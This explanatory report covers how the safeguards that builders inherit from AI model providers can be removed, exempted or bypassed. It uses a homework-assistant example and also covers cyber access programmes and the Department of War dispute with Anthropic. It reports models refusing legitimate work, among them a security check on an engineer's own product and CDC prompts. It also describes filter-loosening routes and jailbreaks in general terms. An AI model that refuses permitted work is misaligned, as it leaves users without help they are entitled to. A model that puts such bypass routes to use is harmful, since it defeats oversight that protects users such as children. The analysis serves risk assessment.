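# Assessing whether an AI provider's safeguards will last: vendor risk for products built on third-party models

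## Which safeguards a product inherits from a model provider, and who can remove them

Vendor risk assessment is how an organisation finds out what could go wrong when it depends on another company's product. For ordinary software, the main concerns are data security, uptime and the supplier's finances. A product built on another company's AI model also depends on the model's safeguards, which are measures that stop people from using the model for something harmful or getting harmful material out of it. The organisation did not design most of these safeguards and cannot watch most of them at work.

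A provider is a company that trains or runs the underlying model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A builder is an organisation that makes a product on the provider's model and has to judge whether the safeguards will last. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning customers send requests and receive answers but never hold the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and change them.

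### From the provider to the pupil

The running example from here on is an invented company that sells schools a homework assistant for pupils aged 11 to 16. The assistant uses a closed model, which the company reaches through a cloud platform, and depends on safeguards about self-harm, sexual content and drugs. The company cannot simply block these subjects, because a pupil may need help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or a biology question about how opioids act on the body. It needs a model that helps with those but still declines a request for methods of self-harm.

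The provider delivers its model to a cloud platform, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry. The homework company buys access there or from a reseller and sells its assistant to the school, whose pupils use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a preprint on governing AI at the point of use, distinguishes a model's developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner because each can defeat different controls. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own data. The homework company is a deployer, and it also becomes a fine-tuner if it trains the model on old exam papers.

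The company that monitors a model's traffic depends on the platform where the builder bought it, even when the model and its training are the same. On Bedrock, AWS copies the provider's software into accounts that only AWS operates, so according to AWS the provider cannot see logs, prompts or answers. When Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was in preview on Microsoft Foundry, the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, while Azure, Microsoft's cloud, handled billing and access, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Since general availability, Anthropic has also offered them on Azure infrastructure that it operates in the United States.

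Responsibility also weakens along the chain. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Considerations for Multi-Vendor AI Solutions* points out that customers are used to a single vendor who takes responsibility for the whole product, but the main contractor in an AI product often depends on models it does not fully control. A school that buys the homework assistant has a contract with the builder, but the builder cannot repair the model if it starts answering questions it used to decline.

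### The layers, and who controls each

AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for customers whose requests a model has refused, traces refusals to the model's training, the provider's written rules and the platform's protections. For the homework assistant, it helps to divide these sources further and add the filters that the builder runs.

The provider trains the model to decline certain requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so the refusals go with the model to every platform. Only the provider can change them in a closed model, usually by releasing a new version, unless it sells customers fine-tuning. According to AWS, refusals differ between model families and even between versions within one family. The software may not flag such a change, because an answer where there used to be a refusal looks like any other answer.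 Teachers will quickly complain if a new version refuses too much, but if it refuses too little, the builder may hear no complaint until a parent reads a conversation. To detect the change earlier, the builder has to measure the refusal rate, the share of prohibited test requests that a system declines. AWS recommends measuring refusals to find out which models get in the way of legitimate work, but a company can use the same measurement to check that the refusals it wants are still there.

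Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that screen requests or answers and block some of them. Either the provider or the platform may run them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has extra classifiers. When they block a request, the builder's software receives a success code and a "refusal" marker in place of the model's text, according to Microsoft's documentation for Claude on Foundry. Software that checks only for error codes will miss the refusal, and the pupil may see a blank answer. A builder can set up a fallback model to answer when a classifier blocks the first model or the first model is unavailable, but the pupil then depends on the fallback model's safeguards.

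The Fable 5 classifiers would do little in any case for the homework company, which needs safeguards for situations such as a thirteen-year-old asking about self-harm. Microsoft ties the classifiers to policies on dual-use material, meaning knowledge with both harmless and dangerous applications. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives two examples of programmes that adjust safeguards for approved customers, and they cover cybersecurity and the life sciences.

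The platform's classifiers come closer to what the company needs. Those on Foundry score text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, but have no category for drugs. According to Microsoft, the default setting blocks content of medium or high severity and lets low severity through. As of December 2025, Microsoft let every customer move the thresholds for its Azure OpenAI models but required approval for turning the filters off. For models that customers reach through what Microsoft calls serverless endpoints, however, it described a switch in June 2026 that lets the customer disable filtering at deployment or later. An engineer at the company building the product may therefore be able to remove the safeguard for those models.

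A builder also has to check whether the platform's filter covers its model. Microsoft applies its guardrails to Foundry models "sold by Azure", and it classes Claude on Foundry as a non-Microsoft product that Azure does not sell. Based on that wording, a company that builds on Claude through Foundry should not assume that the self-harm filter is running. If the product uses an agent (a system in which the model acts through software tools), any filter settings the builder gives the agent entirely replace the model's settings. Microsoft's table also calls the "Low" setting the least restrictive, although it catches the most because it flags everything from low severity upward. A builder who trusted that label and chose "High" for sexual content would block only the most severe material.

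A builder can miss such a loss and ship a product without a filter that worked in testing. On Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported that a custom filter attached to a model worked in the test window but not when an agent called the same model. Varshney (2025), a moderator who answers for Microsoft there, replied that the older agent system might not apply such filters consistently. This is a single forum thread, so it doesn't show how common the fault was.

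Account monitoring works more slowly. The provider or platform searches traffic for signs of misuse and then acts on the customer's account, usually after the answer in question has gone out. Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects, or slow, suspend or end the customer's access. On Bedrock, AWS does the monitoring, and its terms changed during 2026. In April, AWS described the process as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or responses. By early November, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS was keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff could review whatever a classifier had flagged. For most OpenAI models, it kept only the flagged traffic.

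AWS had strengthened a safeguard there, but the change still matters to a company whose users are children, because a pupil's message about self-harm could now be stored and read by a reviewer. The company would learn of a suspected violation from an email to the address on its AWS account, and AWS may suspend customers who do not reply. If AWS or a provider monitored less, the company would get no email.

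The usage policy is the provider's written rules on what customers may do with the model. It gives the provider grounds to act but blocks nothing by itself. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who come through cloud platforms and resellers, and to the end users of other companies' products. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), from the law firm Marks & Clerk, points out that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may therefore be exposed by what its own users do. The rules cover the homework company's subjects unevenly. Anthropic forbids promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm, and forbids sexually explicit content altogether. Its rule on drugs concerns illegal production, acquisition, sale and distribution, so a pupil who asks what a drug feels like does not obviously break it.

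A provider can change its usage policy, which binds customers, on its own. Anthropic announced its latest revision on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The revision tightened rules on weapons and surveillance, and BusinessToday's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reported that it also dropped a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting. The usage policy is the easiest of the provider's layers to monitor because its text is public and a builder who reads the announcements will notice changes. Providers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they will themselves apply at each level of danger.

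The remaining safeguards are the filters the builder adds, which it can change and test whenever it likes. Anthropic restricts its own consumer apps to adults, but it has announced that other companies may put its models into products for minors if they add safety features and tell users they are dealing with AI. It suggests measures such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which is standing instructions that the builder places ahead of every conversation, and it warns that technical measures of this sort "are not infallible". Anthropic audits these companies periodically and can close the account of one that keeps breaking the rules. Under Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, Anthropic trains the refusals and monitors use, while the developer is responsible for safeguards on its own deployment. For drugs,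 Foundry has no filter category and the usage policy covers only illegal dealings, so the homework company's own filter is nearly the only safeguard besides the trained refusals.

### Removal, bypass and the four routes

Removal means that someone entitled or able to change a safeguard switches it off, weakens it or drops it. In a bypass, or jailbreak, the safeguard is still in place but a user gets the prohibited result anyway, for instance by finding a wording that the model fails to recognise. A universal jailbreak works across a class of prohibited requests, so one person's discovery works for everyone who copies it.

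A builder can usefully ask for different things depending on whether a safeguard is removed or bypassed. Removing a safeguard is normally a company's decision, and a contract can require the company to announce it. Nobody at the provider decides on a bypass, and a promise that none will occur would be worth little, so the builder needs to know how much effort a bypass takes and how fast the provider reacts to one.

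Safeguards disappear by four routes:

1. A customer negotiates them away. The result is usually an exemption, a provider's permission for a particular customer to work with fewer safeguards. AWS notes that some provider restrictions are absolute and that others yield to an approval process. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its use restrictions in contracts with governments, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.
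2. The provider revises them of its own accord, through a new model version, a rewritten policy or a changed classifier.
3. Someone gets past them, at a cost in hours and money that researchers have measured.
4. Someone modifies the model, by fine-tuning it or by altering open weights. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, while controls outside it, on the platform, can persist. In April 2026 AWS said that its classifiers might also cover models that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock.

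These do not threaten the homework company equally. An exemption for another customer doesn't affect the pupils' version unless the provider responds to the pressure by changing the model or the rules for everyone. The provider's own revisions will reach the company by the time the old version is retired, whether or not the company wants them. Pupils will try to bypass the safeguards, even if only out of boredom. The company could also modify the model itself, and training it on exam papers to improve its marking may unintentionally weaken its refusals.

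A configuration mistake fits none of the four. If nobody attached a filter to the agent, there was no decision to announce and no attacker to stop, and only a test of the finished product would find the gap.

### Why vendor questionnaires miss this

Companies commonly assess suppliers by questionnaire. In *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Schwenger (2024) offers a sample questionnaire for vendors that use these models. Traditional assessments cover infrastructure security, software vulnerabilities, network security, data protection and the burden of integration. The sample adds items on measures against harmful content, susceptibility to attack, outside testing and the handling of model updates. It has no item on who may switch a safeguard off, for which customers, or with how much notice.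 The closest item is about whether the vendor restricts certain uses on ethical grounds and can customise for sensitive cases. Schwenger calls the sample a work in progress, and other questionnaires may cover this.

There is reason to expect the gap elsewhere, though. Questionnaires of this kind were developed around controls such as encryption, which a vendor either has or lacks and generally applies to all its customers, so a "yes" at signing stays informative for a while. Safeguards on a model can differ between two customers of the same provider, between versions, and between the test window and the agent. The questionnaire also goes to the company the builder has a contract with. If that is the cloud platform, it may not know the provider's plans and cannot commit the provider to anything. According to Loeb & Loeb, audit rights often don't extend to the provider either.

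Lawyers and procurement staff may trust the paperwork more than they should. *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, an opinion piece by Gözüküçük-Ugurlu for an association of privacy professionals, argues that stronger clauses on intellectual property and indemnity reassure legal teams while the dependence on outside models gets too little attention. The piece opens without data on how common this is, but the homework company's case shows how it can happen. Suppose the company asks its platform whether there are safeguards against self-harm content. The platform could truthfully answer yes even if the filter let low-severity material through by default and the provider were about to release a more permissive version of the model.

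## Exemptions that providers grant to approved customers

Customers who want fewer safeguards normally have to apply. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran a programme that gave vetted security teams a model with fewer cybersecurity safeguards. Microsoft let approved customers switch off its content filters, and the large cloud platforms exempted some customers from having their traffic stored or reviewed.

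### Access for security teams

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers ask a model for much the same help as an intruder would, so a safety classifier that stops intruders will often stop testers too.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page describes a scheme that had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and individuals on a paid plan can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

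Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. A firm applying for Red Team Access must also prove that it does red teaming, for instance with a testing accreditation. Applicants must attest to security controls such as multi-factor authentication, and Anthropic keeps a workspace (a separately managed part of a customer's account) inactive until it meets the requirements. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including that it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

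Approval for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards. The biology safeguards stay in place, and the usage policy still applies in full. Anthropic told one customer in an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which the customer published, that it had adjusted the safeguards on the accounts it listed. Anthropic normally keeps approved customers' traffic to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

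The programme now includes a model that Anthropic first gave to very few customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security. By December, all three tiers included newer versions of Mythos, with safeguards that varied by tier, so an independent researcher who passed the checks could use one.

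OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has a Blue and a Red level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced both levels in August. At launch, Blue removed the filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less. In OpenAI's tests, Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

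Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because Sol's training still led it to refuse 98% of the requests. The test is OpenAI's own and contains only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. A model with weaker training might have refused very few of these requests once the filters were gone, so a builder needs to know which layer an exemption removes.

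OpenAI has been stricter with its stronger models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a small group of unnamed testers, including the US government, had full access to the cyber capabilities of Astra, OpenAI's flagship. It also reported that OpenAI planned to widen access through Blue. At the end of November, OpenAI still applied standard safeguards to Astra under Blue unless the customer's organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red.

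OpenAI checks the identity and intended work of applicants for Daybreak, and monitors their use afterwards. An administrator has to enable access, and users then switch it on for individual requests. Customers may not use Daybreak in anything that serves their own customers. OpenAI's help page gives no procedure for withdrawing approval, but it states that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

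Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program gives organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies access to specialised Gemini models for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Google runs background checks on each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use the models, and may not share or resell access.

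### Filters and monitoring on the cloud platforms

Microsoft's content filters matter more to the homework company than the cyber programmes do. Microsoft accepts requests to turn the filters off only from customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. Bell (2026) described one refusal in *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum. Bell's small startup handles sensitive material and had already set its filters to block only high-risk content, but Microsoft still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless. Microsoft rejected the startup's application for modified filters because the startup was "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status at the time.

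Customers can lower other protections without approval. As of December 2025, Microsoft's detection of bypass attempts was on by default, but any customer could turn it off. On Microsoft's service, a developer can also name a different custom filter in the header of a single request, and that filter overrides the one on the deployment (the copy of the model that the customer has set up). Without approval, a developer can loosen the four main content filters this way but not remove them.

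Exemptions from monitoring instead affect what the provider can find out afterwards. Microsoft lets eligible customers with highly confidential data apply to exempt their traffic from storage and staff review. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, the company may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but customers with a Master Agreement, a separately signed contract, are exempt by default, without having to apply. Automated classifiers still check their traffic. In August 2026 Google Cloud also let customers request an opt-out from this logging, but by November it mentioned opt-outs only for other companies' models.

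Until 31 December 2026, customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an Anthropic scheme for large customers, can use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock without AWS storing their traffic. After that, AWS will store their traffic as it does other customers'. Customers can't avoid this by turning storage off in their accounts, because AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock then blocks requests to any model that requires it.

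The two sorts of exemption can also overlap. Anthropic requires human review of flagged traffic for its cyber programme, but says Bedrock doesn't yet support this. For now, it therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they already have an exemption from data retention, so nobody stores the traffic of the Bedrock customers who have fewer cyber safeguards.

| Exemption | Who can get it | What the company checks | What changes | What it still monitors | How it ends |
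|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Identity, security controls, proof of testing work for higher tiers | Cyber safeguards on chosen accounts, workspaces or roles | Stored traffic, with some exceptions | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time over policy violations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak | Organisations; individuals for Blue | Identity, intended work, account security | Filters or refusals on some models; Red adds specialised models | Use of the models | No published procedure; access never guaranteed |
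| Google DeepMind: Fairwind Program | High-priority defenders | Security history and ethical record | Access to specialised models | Members must track their employees' use | No published procedure |
| Microsoft: modified filters | Managed customers and eligible programmes | Eligibility | Content filters on the customer's deployments | Traffic, unless the customer has a separate exemption | Possible suspension after abuse |
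| Microsoft: modified monitoring | Managed customers and eligible programmes | Eligibility, with stricter rules for some advanced models | Storage and human review of traffic | Content filters still run | Possible suspension after abuse |
| Google Cloud: exemption from logging (Google's own models) | Customers with a Master Agreement | Nothing beyond the contract | Storage and human review of prompts | Automated classifiers still run | Possible suspension after abuse |
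| AWS: no storage for Fable 5 | Customers eligible for Anthropic's scheme | Eligibility for the scheme | Storage of traffic | Little until storage resumes | 31 December 2026 |

### When an exemption reaches other customers

Another customer's exemption does not directly affect the homework company if it changes only that customer's account or gives that customer a separate model. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a separate model, so software that calls GPT-5.6 Sol will not receive its answers. Microsoft attaches a modified filter to a particular customer's deployment, and no customer can edit the default filter that others use.

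Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are less clearly separate because they share the same trained model. If a provider trained such a model to refuse less to suit approved customers, everyone using the public version would depend more on its classifiers. A builder can't see this from the outside, so it has to ask the provider.

A change to a provider's default safeguards affects every customer. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's temporary suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The stricter classifier applied to every Fable 5 customer, as a looser one would. Exemption programmes may help ordinary customers, because a provider that gives security teams separate access has less reason to loosen the default in response to their complaints. It is harder to say whether a military contract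 could let one large customer change the rules for the rest.

An exemption can also spread within one company. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval applies to every user in the organisation. In its developer console, Anthropic does not let administrators assign the exemption to the default workspace, and it tells customers to keep their own customers' traffic in a separate workspace.

### The dispute over blocked work

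Many security professionals think the programmes ask too much of them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates across the leading models. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer recounts asking Anthropic's coding tool to look for security problems in his own product. It found one, but its safeguards stopped it partway through. He objected to handing over his passport, giving up any exemption from data retention, and waiting days for an answer that might be no, and he pointed out that criminals don't apply for permission. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, instead, and it confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

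The providers accept part of this complaint. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Providers argue for restricting access because the strongest models would help attackers too. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including sophisticated cyberattacks. Google argues in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access gives trusted defenders time to secure their systems before attackers catch up. Some security professionals agree. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the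 morning and whom Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter called the block the right decision, but suggested that Anthropic looks for published work tied to a specific organisation, which an engineer fixing his own product may not have.

The disagreement depends largely on how much better the restricted models are than the ones anybody can download. If the gap is small, the safeguards mostly inconvenience honest users, because attackers can get similar help elsewhere. If it is large, restricting access gives defenders a real advantage until open-weight models catch up. The engineer's account suggests that the gap is small for routine fixes, but one case can't show whether the same is true for the most advanced attacks. Neither he nor the newsletter gives figures for how many defenders switch to unprotected models or how many attackers the checks keep out.

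### Questions for the homework company

The company has no reason to join a cybersecurity programme for its pupils, but it should still ask the provider about exemptions before signing a contract and again when the terms change.

- Which subjects do the exemptions cover? Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the safeguards on self-harm and sexual content alone. Microsoft's modified filters cover both, so the company should concentrate on those if it uses a model to which they apply.
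- Does approving another customer ever change the model or the default settings? The provider should answer separately for the trained refusals, the classifiers and the usage policy, and say how much notice it would give.
- Does a reseller hold an exemption? If the company buys through a reseller whose deployment has the filters turned off, pupils' messages will pass through without them. The company should ask to see which filter is attached to the deployment it will use.
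- Who on the company's own staff can lower a filter? On Microsoft's platform, a developer could leave a looser filter from testing in the request header by mistake. Using the header to apply a stricter filter has a different problem, because Microsoft ignores it for requests that contain images and uses the default instead. A pupil who uploads a photo of a worksheet would then get weaker protection than one who types the question.
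- Has the company obtained an exemption for some other purpose? Its security engineer might have one for testing the company's servers. If pupils' traffic ran through the same workspace, a pupil who asked how to break into the school's network might get more help than the company intended.
- Would the product still work without an exemption? The company may want the sexual-content filter turned off so that pupils can discuss a set text, but Microsoft could refuse it as it refused Bell's startup. It should design the product around thresholds that any customer can set.
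- What would the provider or platform stop seeing if it no longer stored traffic? Schools may ask for this to protect pupils' privacy. The company would then have to detect misuse itself, and would need to decide how long to keep the conversations and who may read them.

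## Pressure from a dominant customer: the US Department of War and three providers

In an exemption programme, the customer applies and the provider can refuse. In late 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to set the terms itself. It told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic kept two restrictions, the department declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed an agreement that allows "all lawful purposes" and published part of it. Google reportedly agreed to change its filters on request.

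Anthropic challenged the department in two courts, which put much of the dispute on the public record. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that Anthropic supplied through partner platforms. Claude Gov already had fewer safeguards than commercial Claude. By January 2026 its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

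The policy still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used the model.

For about two years the department accepted this. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department demanded a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

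Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would give Americans little protection. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

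On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to every provider. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is too dangerous to buy from and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

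Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The department made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The department relied on a military procurement law that Congress passed in 2010, now section 3252 of Title 10, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract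 wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and expanded on 2 March, lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Anthropic had refused to give up its bans on the first two, so OpenAI's terms as written prohibit slightly more.

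The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than the list. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then ties the limits to existing rules. The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit does not apply where no such rule requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. But the published wording gives a version date only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot see how OpenAI fixed the other rules in place.

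The 2 March additions are firmer. They bar the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI relies more on technical control than on the contract's wording. It claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the classifiers and other protections around the model. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can operate and update its classifiers, not on field devices that might control a weapon. OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the department, and OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms. OpenAI argues that other AI companies weakened their technical safeguards for national security work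 and depended mainly on usage policies. Judge Lin's findings partly support this description in the case of Claude Gov, because no technical measure enforced Anthropic's two bans, although Anthropic still trained its models to follow human values and intentions.

The words "full discretion" appear in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the contract passages it published. Readers therefore can't tell whether the department agreed to that wording, or what would happen if a classifier blocked a lawful, urgent request.

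The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The claim rests on one unnamed source, so it is less certain than the court's findings or OpenAI's own statement. If it is accurate, Google has agreed in advance to help remove safeguards when the government asks.

| Provider | Stated limits | Who controls the classifiers | Who can veto a use | What the public can check |
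|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov, before the designation) | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | The monitor only scored prompts and could not block them; Anthropic could not see the scores | Anthropic could object under the contract but could not stop a use | Undisputed facts in Judge Lin's order |
| OpenAI (terms of 28 February and 2 March 2026) | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI's classifiers could block a request; OpenAI could end the contract after a breach | Selected contract wording and OpenAI's explanation |
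| Google (as reported) | Unknown | Google, which reportedly adjusts filters on request | Unknown | A news report relying on one unnamed source |

Anthropic insisted on stricter wording but had almost no way to enforce it, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and says it kept the means of enforcement. Anthropic's contract would rule out more if the department keeps its promises. If the department broke them, Anthropic would probably never know. OpenAI might notice if its classifiers recognise the forbidden use, but nobody outside OpenAI and the department can test whether they do.

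### Why a restriction can itself be a supply risk

The government's argument starts from the premise that any customer that builds a tool into its operations has to know the tool will work when needed. If the supplier decides which lawful uses to allow, the customer depends on that decision as well as on the product. An office worker loses a few minutes when a model declines a request, but a military unit could lose much more.

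Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on, because commanders then can't be sure what they have bought.

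Michael made a similar point in a television interview in November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan repost, quotes at length. Much of the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers. He argued that if Anthropic's terms stop those companies from using Claude on weapons, Anthropic is a risk to the supply chain even if it never works on a military system itself.

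Some incidents in the record fit this worry. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the red lines. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to stop it.

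The more alarming claims did not hold up. In the four-page memo behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic showed that it could not access a Claude Gov model after deployment. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only replace it with a newly trained one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

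It fell back on the possibility that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into a model before delivering it. The worry has some basis, since testing might miss such a change, but it applies to every provider, including one that has signed the "all lawful uses" clause. Lin therefore concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the department's terms.

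### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She had to decide whether the department could label Anthropic a national security risk and forbid its contractors to deal with the company. Nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. She relied on the government's own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo attributed the growing risk to Anthropic's hostility "through the press". The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without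 the speech.

The government argued that it would have acted even without Anthropic's public statements. It noted that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without consequences, and that the department acted only after Anthropic refused the clause. Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and granted clearances. Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

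Lin also found that the department had broken the 2010 procurement law. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The law lets the department keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems, but not make every contractor drop that supplier. It also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the record did not show which alternatives the department had considered. The government had also not given Anthropic the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires before imposing such a penalty.

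Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the court entered no judgment against some agencies because they had taken no action or only temporary measures. Lin permanently blocked the designation but, as MeriTalk reported, left the department free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and its dissent

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's challenge to the designation under the 2018 Supply Chain Security Act. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime military procurement.

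On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao agreed with him. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

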